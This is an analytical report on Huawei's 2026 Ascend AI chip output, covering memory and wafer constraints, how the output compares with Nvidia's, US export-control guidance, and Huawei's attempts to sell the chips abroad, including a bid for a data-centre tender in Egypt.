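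Chinese buyers appear to have still preferred Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips and used the 950PR only to run it. In *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models*, Liu and Osawa reported that the company had also decided to train some models on Huawei chips, after government pressure on technology companies to buy Chinese. It kept using Nvidia chips for its largest models. Several smuggling cases in 2026 also showed that some Chinese buyers would break the law to get Nvidia chips. Huawei had little to offer them instead, because the 950DT, the version meant for training, was not due until the fourth quarter.

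Lack of alternatives also best explains why the 910C sold out. Large customers had been reluctant to buy it, but by August they could not get as many as they wanted. Smaller Chinese suppliers also benefited. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and gave up some it had reserved for itself, according to one of Reuters' sources. Huawei was already ByteDance's largest domestic supplier. If ByteDance had preferred Ascends to all other chips, it would have had less reason to buy so many from a minor competitor, unless Huawei could not supply enough.

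Customers who first bought Ascends because they had no choice may stay with them. Nvidia warned investors in August that its absence was helping competitors gain customers and developers. On 30 September, DeepSeek published software that lets programmers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Ascend chips. This makes switching easier, though each model still needs tuning and testing. DeepSeek was also planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 950DTs, mainly for inference, according to Bloomberg, as cited in TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). At the price Huawei was quoting in September, those chips alone would cost about $6 billion, half of what Huawei had expected to earn from all its AI chips in 2026.

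## How many Ascend chips Huawei can make in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI started by listing the kinds of memory Huawei could get, then matched each kind to the chip it fits and calculated how many chips Huawei could complete with that supply. The table gives the results, also converted to H100-equivalents (one equals the computing power of one Nvidia H100).

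| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents | Part most likely to limit output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 | Logic dies from SMIC |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 339,000 | The remaining stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | HBM from CXMT |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | HBM from the grey market |
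| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | |

The unit counts and the total of 880,000 come from Epoch AI. The H100-equivalents for each chip apply its conversion method to Huawei's specifications.

### How Epoch AI reached 1.5 million

Half of the total, 750,000 950PRs, is Huawei's own target. Epoch AI took that figure from press reports and judged that CXMT made enough LPDDR to supply hundreds of thousands of the chips, but it did not separately estimate how many logic dies SMIC could deliver. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) attributed the target to two insiders, who said in March that mass production would begin in April and full shipments in the second half of the year. Any delay at SMIC would reduce the number Huawei ships.

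For the 910C, Epoch AI counted 280,000 chips from the HBM left over at the end of 2025. It added 150,000 because Huawei had used smuggled memory instead of part of its stockpile that year. Huawei can't use this memory to relieve the shortage of 950DTs. Most of it is HBM2E, an earlier generation that is too slow for the 950DT, and it comes in 16-gigabyte stacks. The 950DT has room for only four stacks and needs at least 24 gigabytes in each.

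The 910C also needs logic dies. If a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes, making 430,000 working chips takes about 1.1 million dies. At the same failure rate, Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have taken 2.5 to 2.8 million. The total is roughly 700,000 to 1 million more than the 2.9 million dies Huawei is thought to have obtained from TSMC. SMIC would have to make the rest by the end of 2026, and dies this large are hard to make on its machines.

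The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory depend on how fast CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would reach 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches that rate in December, and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend. Only wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026 can therefore end up in chips finished in 2026. Their total is lower than the 360,000 wafers that a full year at 30,000 a month would produce.

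If CXMT expanded at a steady pace, it started at most 25,000 HBM wafers in the last five months of 2025 and about 86,000 from January to July 2026. The total, at most about 111,000, is less than a third of 360,000. Epoch AI says its two corrections cut the estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

Epoch AI then assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and that the rest goes to competitors such as Cambricon and Alibaba. It also assumes that Huawei gets all the HBM made by XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, and that XMC produces a tenth as much as CXMT.

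The result also depends on which 950DT Huawei makes. Huawei lists one version with 144 gigabytes of memory and one with 96, both with a memory speed of 4 terabytes per second. This suggests that both have four working stacks, because a 144-gigabyte chip with one faulty stack would have 108 gigabytes and a speed of only 3 terabytes per second. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version uses stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve. Eight-die stacks are easier for CXMT to make, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei ships only this version in 2026. If each chip had 144 gigabytes instead, the same amount of memory would be enough for about 160,000 chips.

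The figure for smuggled memory is the least certain. Epoch AI calculated it, like its smuggling estimate for 2025, from two distributors' revenue and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Reuters' reporting on grey-market prices suggests the distributors may have charged more, in which case their revenue represents less memory and fewer chips. But Epoch AI's method would also miss memory that arrived by other routes. The 80,000 chips attributed to smuggled memory are only about 5 percent of the total, so even a large error would not change the overall estimate much.

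### Whether CXMT made enough HBM

Reports from late 2026 suggest that the figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory is too high. Because of the five-month delay, CXMT would have needed to be making HBM in quantity by early summer, and Korean reports disagreed about whether it could. ZDNet Korea reported that CXMT's HBM3, the generation the 950DT needs, was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production within the year, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. But ET News reported that CXMT would begin mass-producing HBM3 in stacks of eight and was converting about 20 percent of its memory output to HBM, according to Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*. The estimates Epoch AI used put that share at about 9 percent for 2026.

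The autumn reports support the more pessimistic estimates. CXMT had begun making HBM3E, a faster generation of high-bandwidth memory, but only in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. At the end of October, it planned to start regular HBM3E production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, attributes these figures to Reuters. By Epoch AI's timing, memory from wafers started in November would not be in finished Ascend chips until spring 2027.

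CXMT could still have made ordinary HBM3 for Huawei earlier in the year. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping what it called its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. To reach 240,000 chips, Huawei would have needed either a large unidentified source or more foreign memory than Epoch AI assumed.

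Huawei's revenue forecast also suggests fewer 950DTs. At the prices Reuters gives for the start of 2026, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about 84 billion yuan, or $12.5 billion. In May, Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from all its AI chips that year. Another 320,000 950DTs would add $6.4 billion even at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, and Huawei was quoting nearly twice that price in September. The forecast was based on orders already received, so it may leave out 950DTs ordered later. Still, it is consistent with a plan to deliver few of them before 2027.

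If Huawei finished no 950DTs in 2026 but met the other two estimates, it would make 1.18 million Ascends. The shortfall would mainly affect customers' training and decode work. Based on the figure TrendForce cited, DeepSeek's planned data centre alone would take at least half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power

Huawei is further behind Nvidia in total computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei, and the average Nvidia chip is about seven times as powerful. That puts Nvidia's output at about 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's at 880,000, or 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the share is only 6 percent.

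Epoch AI converts Ascend chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed in 8-bit calculations by the H100's, which is 1,979 teraflops. A 950 delivers about 1,000 teraflops, so it counts as roughly half an H100. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit calculations, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds for that chip. The 910C delivers 780 teraflops and the H100 delivers 989, so a 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100.

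By this measure the 910C is more powerful than the newer 950, which performs slightly more calculations per second but only by using lower-precision numbers. The 910Cs make up 29 percent of Epoch AI's 1.5 million units and 39 percent of their computing power, so the end of the foreign stockpile will reduce Huawei's output of computing power more than its output of chips. If a 910B is worth half a 910C, Huawei's 2025 output came to about 560,000 H100-equivalents. Because the 950 is less powerful by this measure, computing power then grows by less than 60 percent in 2026, while the number of chips grows by almost 90 percent.

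These figures are theoretical maximum speeds. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, DeepSeek's researchers concluded that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. The maximum speeds also don't account for memory, so the 950PR and 950DT score the same even though the 950DT can read its memory two and a half times as fast. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real disadvantage is probably larger than the figures show, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's.

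### The process SMIC uses for the 950

Since the 950PR probably doesn't use HBM, its output depends mainly on the supply of logic dies. SMIC makes them with N+3, the third generation of its 7-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Kirin 9030, a phone chip made with the same process, and measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre (*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, 2026). That is slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a mature process in the same class.

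SMIC needs a more difficult process to reach that density. The finest wires in the Kirin 9030 are 32.5 nanometres apart, while those in the N6 chip that Ahmad and Wagner examined are about 40 nanometres apart. At 40 nanometres a factory can use double patterning, in which it prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the originals, leaving two lines for every one it printed. Double patterning isn't enough at 32.5 nanometres, and SMIC appears to repeat the procedure to get four lines from each original.

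TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) concluded that N+3 would not be a viable way to make AI chips for data centres, because yields would be too low for dies much larger than a phone processor. The 950PR went into mass production at about the same time, so SMIC evidently can make such chips. Yields may still be as low as TechInsights expected. Buyers with few alternatives may pay enough to cover the cost of many defective dies, and TechInsights acknowledged that China might persist with the process even if it failed commercially.

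### Why Huawei chose smaller dies

A simple formula gives an estimate of how much the 950's smaller dies raise yield. Suppose that defects land at random on a wafer and that any defect ruins the die it hits. A die then has an average number of defects equal to its area multiplied by the defect density, and the chance that it has none is:

*yield = exp(−area × defect density)*

At an illustrative density of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a 910C die of 665 square millimetres has 1.33 defects on average, and about 26 percent of such dies have none. A 950 die of 400 square millimetres averages 0.8 defects, and about 45 percent have none.

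Smaller dies also fit more closely on a round wafer. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and holds about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. The next table combines the two effects for several defect densities.

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Working dies per wafer at 665 mm² | Working dies per wafer at 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 67% | 41 | 96 |
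| 0.2 | 26% | 45% | 21 | 64 |
| 0.26 | 18% | 35% | 14 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 7% | 20% | 6 | 29 |

Switching to smaller dies triples the number of working dies from each wafer at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, and multiplies it by about five at 0.4. The switch therefore helps most when the defect rate is high.

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, but it can be roughly estimated from two yield figures. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of Kirin phone dies are good. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, which would give an 800-square-millimetre die a yield of 12 percent. In May 2025 the brokerage Mizuho estimated a yield of about 30 percent for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). If Mizuho meant the yield of single dies, the formula gives 0.18 defects per square centimetre. Neither figure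 describes the 950 directly. The formula is also somewhat pessimistic, because designers can often switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest.

Huawei gave up some performance to get these yields. The 950 has 40 percent less logic silicon than the 910C, and the denser N+3 process makes up for only part of the loss. McGuire saw the 950's lower performance as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in large numbers. Huawei may have accepted a weaker chip because smaller dies provide more total computing power from SMIC's limited output. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, they give about 80 percent more working silicon per wafer.

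A good die is wasted if its packaging fails. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of packages work. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, heard from industry sources that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

### SMIC's capacity and production time

Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million 950s of both kinds. Huawei would need about 2.7 million good dies to make that many if 80 percent of packages worked. SMIC would have to process about 42,000 wafers if 45 percent of the dies worked, or about 93,000 if 20 percent did. Nikkei Asia reported that China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips a month in early 2026, or at most 240,000 a year at that rate. The 950 would use between a sixth and two-fifths of that output.

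That is possible, but the same production lines also had to supply Huawei's phones, the remaining 910C dies and SMIC's other customers. Only some of the 20,000 wafers are made on N+3, which both the Kirin 9030 and the 950 use. Neither company has said how much N+3 capacity exists. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have more than enough capacity for Ascend dies by the end of 2025, but their estimate of its wafer output was more than twice Nikkei Asia's. In its projections from Chinese HBM, Epoch AI also assumes that memory runs out first, and it says the figures are upper bounds if logic or packaging is the tighter limit.

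Production time probably limited the supply of 950PR chips in 2026 as much as capacity did. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC would therefore have to start a wafer by the end of April for its chips to be ready by the end of December. DeepSeek released V4 in late April, so even if SMIC immediately gave Huawei more capacity to meet the resulting orders, most of the additional chips would arrive in 2027.

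The long cycle also raises doubts about the 750,000 target. If the mass production that insiders expected in April meant starting the first production wafers, no chips would have come out until about December. Huawei planned to ship in volume well before that, so either SMIC had probably started wafers in 2025 or the cycle is shorter than JP Morgan thinks. Xu said in mid-September that few 950PRs had reached the market, so either way Huawei would have had to deliver most of the 750,000 in the last three and a half months of the year.

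A slow production line also takes longer to improve, because engineers who change a step to reduce defects may wait months for finished chips before they know whether it worked. TSMC can complete more than twice as many rounds of changes in the same time.

### How other estimates compare

Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is limited confirmation, because half of Epoch AI's total also comes from a Huawei target. If Huawei's plans were too optimistic, both numbers would be too high.

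Patel and colleagues were much more pessimistic in September 2025, expecting Huawei to make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. They thought CXMT could supply only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory that they had ruled out for large-scale inference.

The two forecasts nearly agree on how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. A 950DT needs four HBM stacks, half as many as a 910C. If Huawei got three-quarters of CXMT's 2 million stacks, it could assemble 375,000 950DTs, of which 300,000 would work. Epoch AI estimates 240,000. But Epoch AI took its wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, so a mistake about CXMT's expansion would affect both forecasts.

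Later in September 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips, so the report doesn't support Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips. The two accounts also disagree about 2025. Bloomberg's sources described 600,000 910Cs as about double the 2025 level, which implies about 300,000 that year, while Epoch AI puts 2025 output of 910Cs at 610,000.

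McGuire's middle scenario for 2026 is 1 million chips, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, and his high scenario is 2 million. He calls the high scenario very aggressive and uses it to show that Huawei would trail far behind Nvidia even with that many chips. Huawei produces under 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in the middle scenario and about 4 percent in the high one. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip output and of its computing power relative to Nvidia's both fall between McGuire's two scenarios.

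McGuire also says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, far below the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues projected. Patel and colleagues do give a similar number, 250,000 to 300,000, but for the 910Cs that Huawei could make with CXMT's memory in 2026.

The lowest figure came from the US Commerce Department, which said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. The department may have counted only chips with Chinese-made dies, which would leave out most of what Huawei shipped, but McGuire does not give its method. Either way, the figure is a poor guide to 2026 because it predates the 950PR.

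### Output in 2028 and 2030

For the years after 2026, Epoch AI first estimates how much Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, leaving out smuggled memory, the old stockpile and chips such as the 950PR. Huawei's output would then rise from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. Epoch AI expects CXMT to be starting 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, with 65 percent of the memory going to Huawei as competitors claim more. Nvidia's output would grow to nearly 100 million H100-equivalents over the same period, so Huawei would still make about 1 percent as much.

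Just under 1 million chips is slightly more than Huawei's estimated output from all sources in 2026. Chinese HBM would therefore need about two years to replace both the output Huawei is losing as the stockpile runs out and the chips that don't use HBM. Huawei could avoid a drop in 2027 if it keeps making chips like the 950PR, but Epoch AI sees no sign of this in the memory specifications on Huawei's roadmap.

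In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much working HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and 2.7 times as much computing power for each gigabyte of it. That gives Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. Epoch AI expects the difference in HBM to shrink to 11 times by 2028, as CXMT expands and wastes less, and the difference in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times. Nvidia would then have about 100 times as much computing power in total.

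By 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips matters almost as much as the shortage of memory, and after that it becomes the larger problem if Chinese HBM production keeps growing. Nvidia's current B300 is 6.75 times as fast as a 950 in 4-bit calculations, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The result for 2028 depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra chip has. Reports range from 192 gigabytes to 1 terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. With more memory in each chip, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be smaller, but the same supply of HBM would also make fewer chips.

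Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters mainly for decode. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM will have 1.4 percent of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has since moved the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters. Epoch AI made its projections before this change, but an earlier 960 would not necessarily raise Huawei's total computing power. According to Huawei's 2025 specifications, the 960 has twice the computing power and twice the memory of a 144-gigabyte 950DT. As long as HBM supply limits production, Huawei can make only half as many 960s as 950DTs, which provide the same total computing power.

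To get more from each gigabyte, Huawei would have to put more logic in each chip, which would use more of SMIC's wafers. Denser circuits will help only a little. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could fit about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly a fifth more than N+3. They expect it to be harder to develop than N+3 was.

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on top of another. Yield is again a problem, because both layers have to work. In Epoch AI's phone example, 70 percent of individual dies work, so about half of two-layer stacks would. With dies of 800 square millimetres, only about 1 percent of stacks would work. Huawei is starting with phone chips and does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028, using much denser dies.

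Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, it would produce only about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers smuggling that much implausible.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month, 30 percent of them for HBM. That is 18 times the HBM capacity Epoch expects at the end of 2026. The wafer total is well above the 1.4 million in some published forecasts. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. This estimate is much rougher than the one for 2026 because it relies on guesses about the Ascend 980, whose specifications Huawei has not published.

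## Offers to foreign buyers, 2025 to September 2026

By mid-September 2026, Huawei had been trying to sell Ascend chips abroad for more than a year, but neither the company nor any foreign customer had announced a completed sale. Huawei had made offers to several governments and companies, bid in one government tender and signed up distributors in South Korea. The table shows how far each known case had progressed.

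| Market | Chips | Number | Status in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 910B | Low thousands | Offered in 2025, no sign of interest |
| Saudi Arabia | 910B | Low thousands | Offered in 2025, talks but no known deal |
| Thailand | 910B | Low thousands | Offered in 2025, outcome unclear |
| Latin America | 950 series | Not stated | Huawei considering use in its own cloud |
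| South Korea | 950PR and 950DT | Not stated | Distributors signed, launch planned for the fourth quarter |
| Egypt | 950 series, possibly some 910Bs | 2,008 | Bid submitted, no known award |
| Malaysia | 910C | Unclear | Government evaluating, no decision |

Most of this information comes from Bloomberg, which relied largely on unnamed sources. The Egyptian case has the best evidence, because Bloomberg's reporters also saw documents from the bid.

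### Offers of older chips in 2025

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about buying the 910B. It was offering each of them a few thousand chips at most, according to the copy of the story published by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Huawei was unwilling to export the better 910C because it had too few and wanted to sell those to Chinese companies that could not get the best American chips.

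These offers were small. If a 910B has half the computing power of a 910C, 3,000 of them have about as much as 1,200 Nvidia H100s. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia had recently made deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips, to be delivered over several years. A few thousand 910Bs could let a customer try Huawei's technology but could not replace those orders.

Huawei also offered foreign customers remote access to a CloudMatrix 384 in China, a system built from 384 Ascend 910C chips. This let the company demonstrate its best chip without exporting any, and it could return the computing time to Chinese customers when a trial ended. But a foreign government would have had to send its data to China, so the offer didn't suit governments that wanted their own computing power to keep data at home.

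Bloomberg's sources knew of no finalised deals. Potential customers in the Emirates, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, had shown no interest. Saudi Arabia seemed more open, and one source described talks with the Saudi Data and AI Authority as advanced. The authority would not comment on the talks.

Saudi Arabia and the Emirates wanted American chips for their big data centres, though they did not avoid Chinese technology in general. In *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, Lee (2026) counts dozens of agreements since 2018 between Chinese technology companies and partners in the two countries, including a 2020 Saudi agreement with Huawei on AI for Arabic text and speech. Many were for surveillance and smart-city projects, which need far less computing power than training a leading model.

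In July 2025, foreign buyers could not be sure of getting American chips, because the US Commerce Department had not yet approved the shipments. Officials in Washington disagreed about how Huawei's offers should affect that decision. Some wanted to approve American sales quickly, before Huawei could tie customers to its technology and later sell them more. Others thought that an offer of a few thousand second-best chips showed how little Huawei could supply, so the United States had time to negotiate security conditions.

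In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of American chips to G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned AI company. According to *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026), the department moved the Emirates into the same export category as close American allies in July 2026. With better access to Nvidia chips, Gulf buyers had even less reason to want the 910B.

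### The American warning about Ascend chips

Anyone buying an Ascend chip also had to consider US law, even if no American company took part in the sale. On 13 May 2025, BIS warned that just using one of these chips could violate US export controls, and explained why in *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025).

General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service an item covered by US export rules if they know that someone has broken those rules in connection with it. BIS argues that the rules cover Chinese AI chips because Chinese companies probably design them with American software or make them on equipment that depends on American technology. The United States used a similar argument in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

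If the rules cover an Ascend chip, Huawei and its manufacturer needed one American licence to send the design files to the factory and another to send the finished chips back. Huawei's presence on the Entity List created a further licence requirement. BIS concludes that the companies probably broke the rules when they made the chip, unless they had these licences. A customer who knows this and uses the chip anyway may also be breaking the rules.

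BIS calls this a presumption and does not present evidence about any particular chip. It tells buyers to check with their supplier that the necessary licences exist. Huawei probably cannot show them, because the controls are meant to stop it from making advanced chips. The penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. For a foreign company or government, the most serious threat is probably losing access to American technology, which could include Nvidia chips.

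The only exemption is for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse or evaluate its technical capabilities, for example by taking it apart. A government that ran its own services on a small trial system would probably not qualify.

The guidance names the 910B, the 910C and the 910D, which Huawei had not released. It does not name the 950, which Huawei announced four months later, but BIS notes that its list is not exhaustive and that the presumption covers any Chinese chip that meets a performance threshold. US rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes, and the threshold for data-centre chips is 4,800. The 910C scores about 12,500 (780 × 16) and the 950 about 8,000 (1,000 × 8), so the presumption would cover the newer chip too.

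The Commerce Department soon softened its public description of the guidance. It had first announced that using Ascends "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The revised press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers only to "the risks of using" Chinese AI chips. The Japan Times reported the change and the Chinese government's accusation that the United States was undermining trade talks the two countries had just held in Geneva.

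The new wording made a violation sound less certain, but BIS still addresses the guidance to people and companies "in the United States and abroad". In *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, the law firm Crowell & Moring read the guidance as effectively prohibiting both Americans and foreigners from using, selling or financing the named chips. The firm also noted that BIS's usual licence exceptions for advanced chips do not apply, so a buyer would need a separate waiver.

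### Malaysia's retracted announcement

Six days after the warning, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced what would have been the first large foreign deployment of Ascends. In her prepared speech at the launch of a national AI infrastructure programme, she said that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). Bloomberg later described these units as chips.

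Her office retracted the remarks the next day without giving a reason, and the trade ministry said the government was not involved in the project. A Bloomberg story carried by Taipei Times (2025) described the reversal as a sign of Malaysia's delicate position between the United States and China. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had already shared reports of the speech as an argument for repealing the Biden administration's limits on American AI chip exports.

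Teo had also said that the programme's first system was already running on eight Ascends. The Malaysian company Skyvast operated the system and ran a DeepSeek model on it, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascends in Malaysia. If both statements were true, Skyvast must have obtained the chips some other way, perhaps from a reseller. Eight chips would fill only one typical AI server, so even if Skyvast had them, they would be little evidence of Huawei's ability to export in quantity.

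### Plans for South Korea and Latin America

Huawei also began preparing to sell its newer chips in countries where it had no large customer. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Launch AI Chip in Korea Next Year* reported that Balian Wang, the head of Huawei Korea, said in December 2025 that the company would launch Ascend products in Korea in 2026 to give Korean companies "a second option beyond Nvidia". Huawei planned to sell complete clusters instead of individual chips, according to the Korean outlet Financial News.

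Tom's Hardware's *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* relayed a report from the Korean newspaper ETNews that Huawei had signed agreements with two distributors, Hansol PNS and SK Shieldus, and was working on prices, marketing and technical training. Huawei planned to introduce the 950PR, the 950DT and the Atlas 950 system in the fourth quarter of 2026. TrendForce, citing the same newspaper, added that Huawei might use a separate brand name in South Korea. The distributor agreements do not mean that any customer has ordered chips. One full Atlas 950 system would need 8,192 chips, four times as many as Huawei offered Egypt.

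Huawei pitched the 950PR as much faster than Nvidia's H20 at running models, at about a quarter of the price. But Korean companies could buy better Nvidia chips than the H20, and the price claim is doubtful. A 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan ($9,000) in China at the start of 2026. If that was a quarter of the H20's price, an H20 would cost about $36,000, which is within the range that Tom's Hardware gives for Nvidia's flagship chips. Huawei must have been planning a deep discount for Korean customers or comparing prices on a different basis.

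Huawei showed the Atlas 950 outside China for the first time at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026*. In a press release for the event, Huawei offered its systems as a new option for customers worldwide and said it had released all of its CANN software as open source.

Mark Chen, president of Huawei Cloud Latin America, said in June 2026 that the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in its own cloud and AI services in the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Huawei would rent out the chips' computing power instead of selling the chips. It could start with a small number and add more when supply improved, without having to deliver a whole cluster to one customer. Chen gave no timeline and said that deployment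 of the 950 family was still at an early stage even in China.

### The Egyptian tender

In August 2026 Huawei made a much more specific proposal to Egypt, in response to a government tender for AI data centres. It offered 1,408 chips from the 950 series for a cloud to train AI models, and another 600 chips, either from the same series or older 910Bs, for two clusters to run the models. Huawei proposed to build the project in 12 months. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*, identifies the newer chip as the 950DT.

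Huawei was probably proposing a smaller version of the Atlas 950, because 1,408 chips would exactly fill 22 of that system's 64-chip racks. At 250,000 yuan each, the price Huawei was quoting for a 950DT in China, all 2,008 chips would cost about $75 million. Networking, buildings and software would add to this, while using 910Bs for the two smaller clusters would reduce it.

Bloomberg estimated that 2,008 950DTs would have about as much computing power for training as a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. Epoch AI's comparison of the 950 with Nvidia's B300 similarly implies that about 300 B300s would match the Egyptian order. That is far too little computing power to train a leading general-purpose model in a reasonable time, but it could be enough to adapt existing models and run them for government departments.

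The intended uses included military work, surveillance and other government services. Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper that published Bloomberg's report in Arabic, gives details from the 102-page presentation. Huawei bid with iFlytek, a Chinese AI company on the US Entity List since 2019. The two offered systems to identify vehicles and people using a national population database, and a platform that would show a whole city on one screen. One slide included the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security among examples of video applications.

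When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and other companies about forming a group to make a rival offer. Bloomberg said this might be the first time the United States and China had competed directly for a government AI data centre. Egypt had not been a priority for American AI companies or diplomats before then. The unnamed sources did not make clear whether American officials had threatened Egypt with penalties under the 2025 guidance.

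The United States could also influence the outcome through export licences, which American companies have needed since 2023 to send advanced AI chips to Egypt. The US government could approve an American project on condition that Egypt limited how it used the chips, but it was unclear whether the conditions would restrict surveillance or military uses. Egypt could use Huawei's bid to ask for better terms.

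President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September for his first visit in a decade. Egypt was still considering Huawei's proposal on 31 August, according to the Arabic news outlet Alhurra. Al-Monitor's *Xi makes first Egypt visit in decade* (2026) also linked the visit to the bid. Xi and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi agreed to expand cooperation on AI and technology, but no contract for Huawei was announced.

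After Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met an American group of data-centre developers. Egypt then announced its first large AI data centre, a $1 billion, 200-megawatt project using Nvidia technology. The American project was much larger than Huawei's, whose two thousand AI chips would need only a few megawatts.

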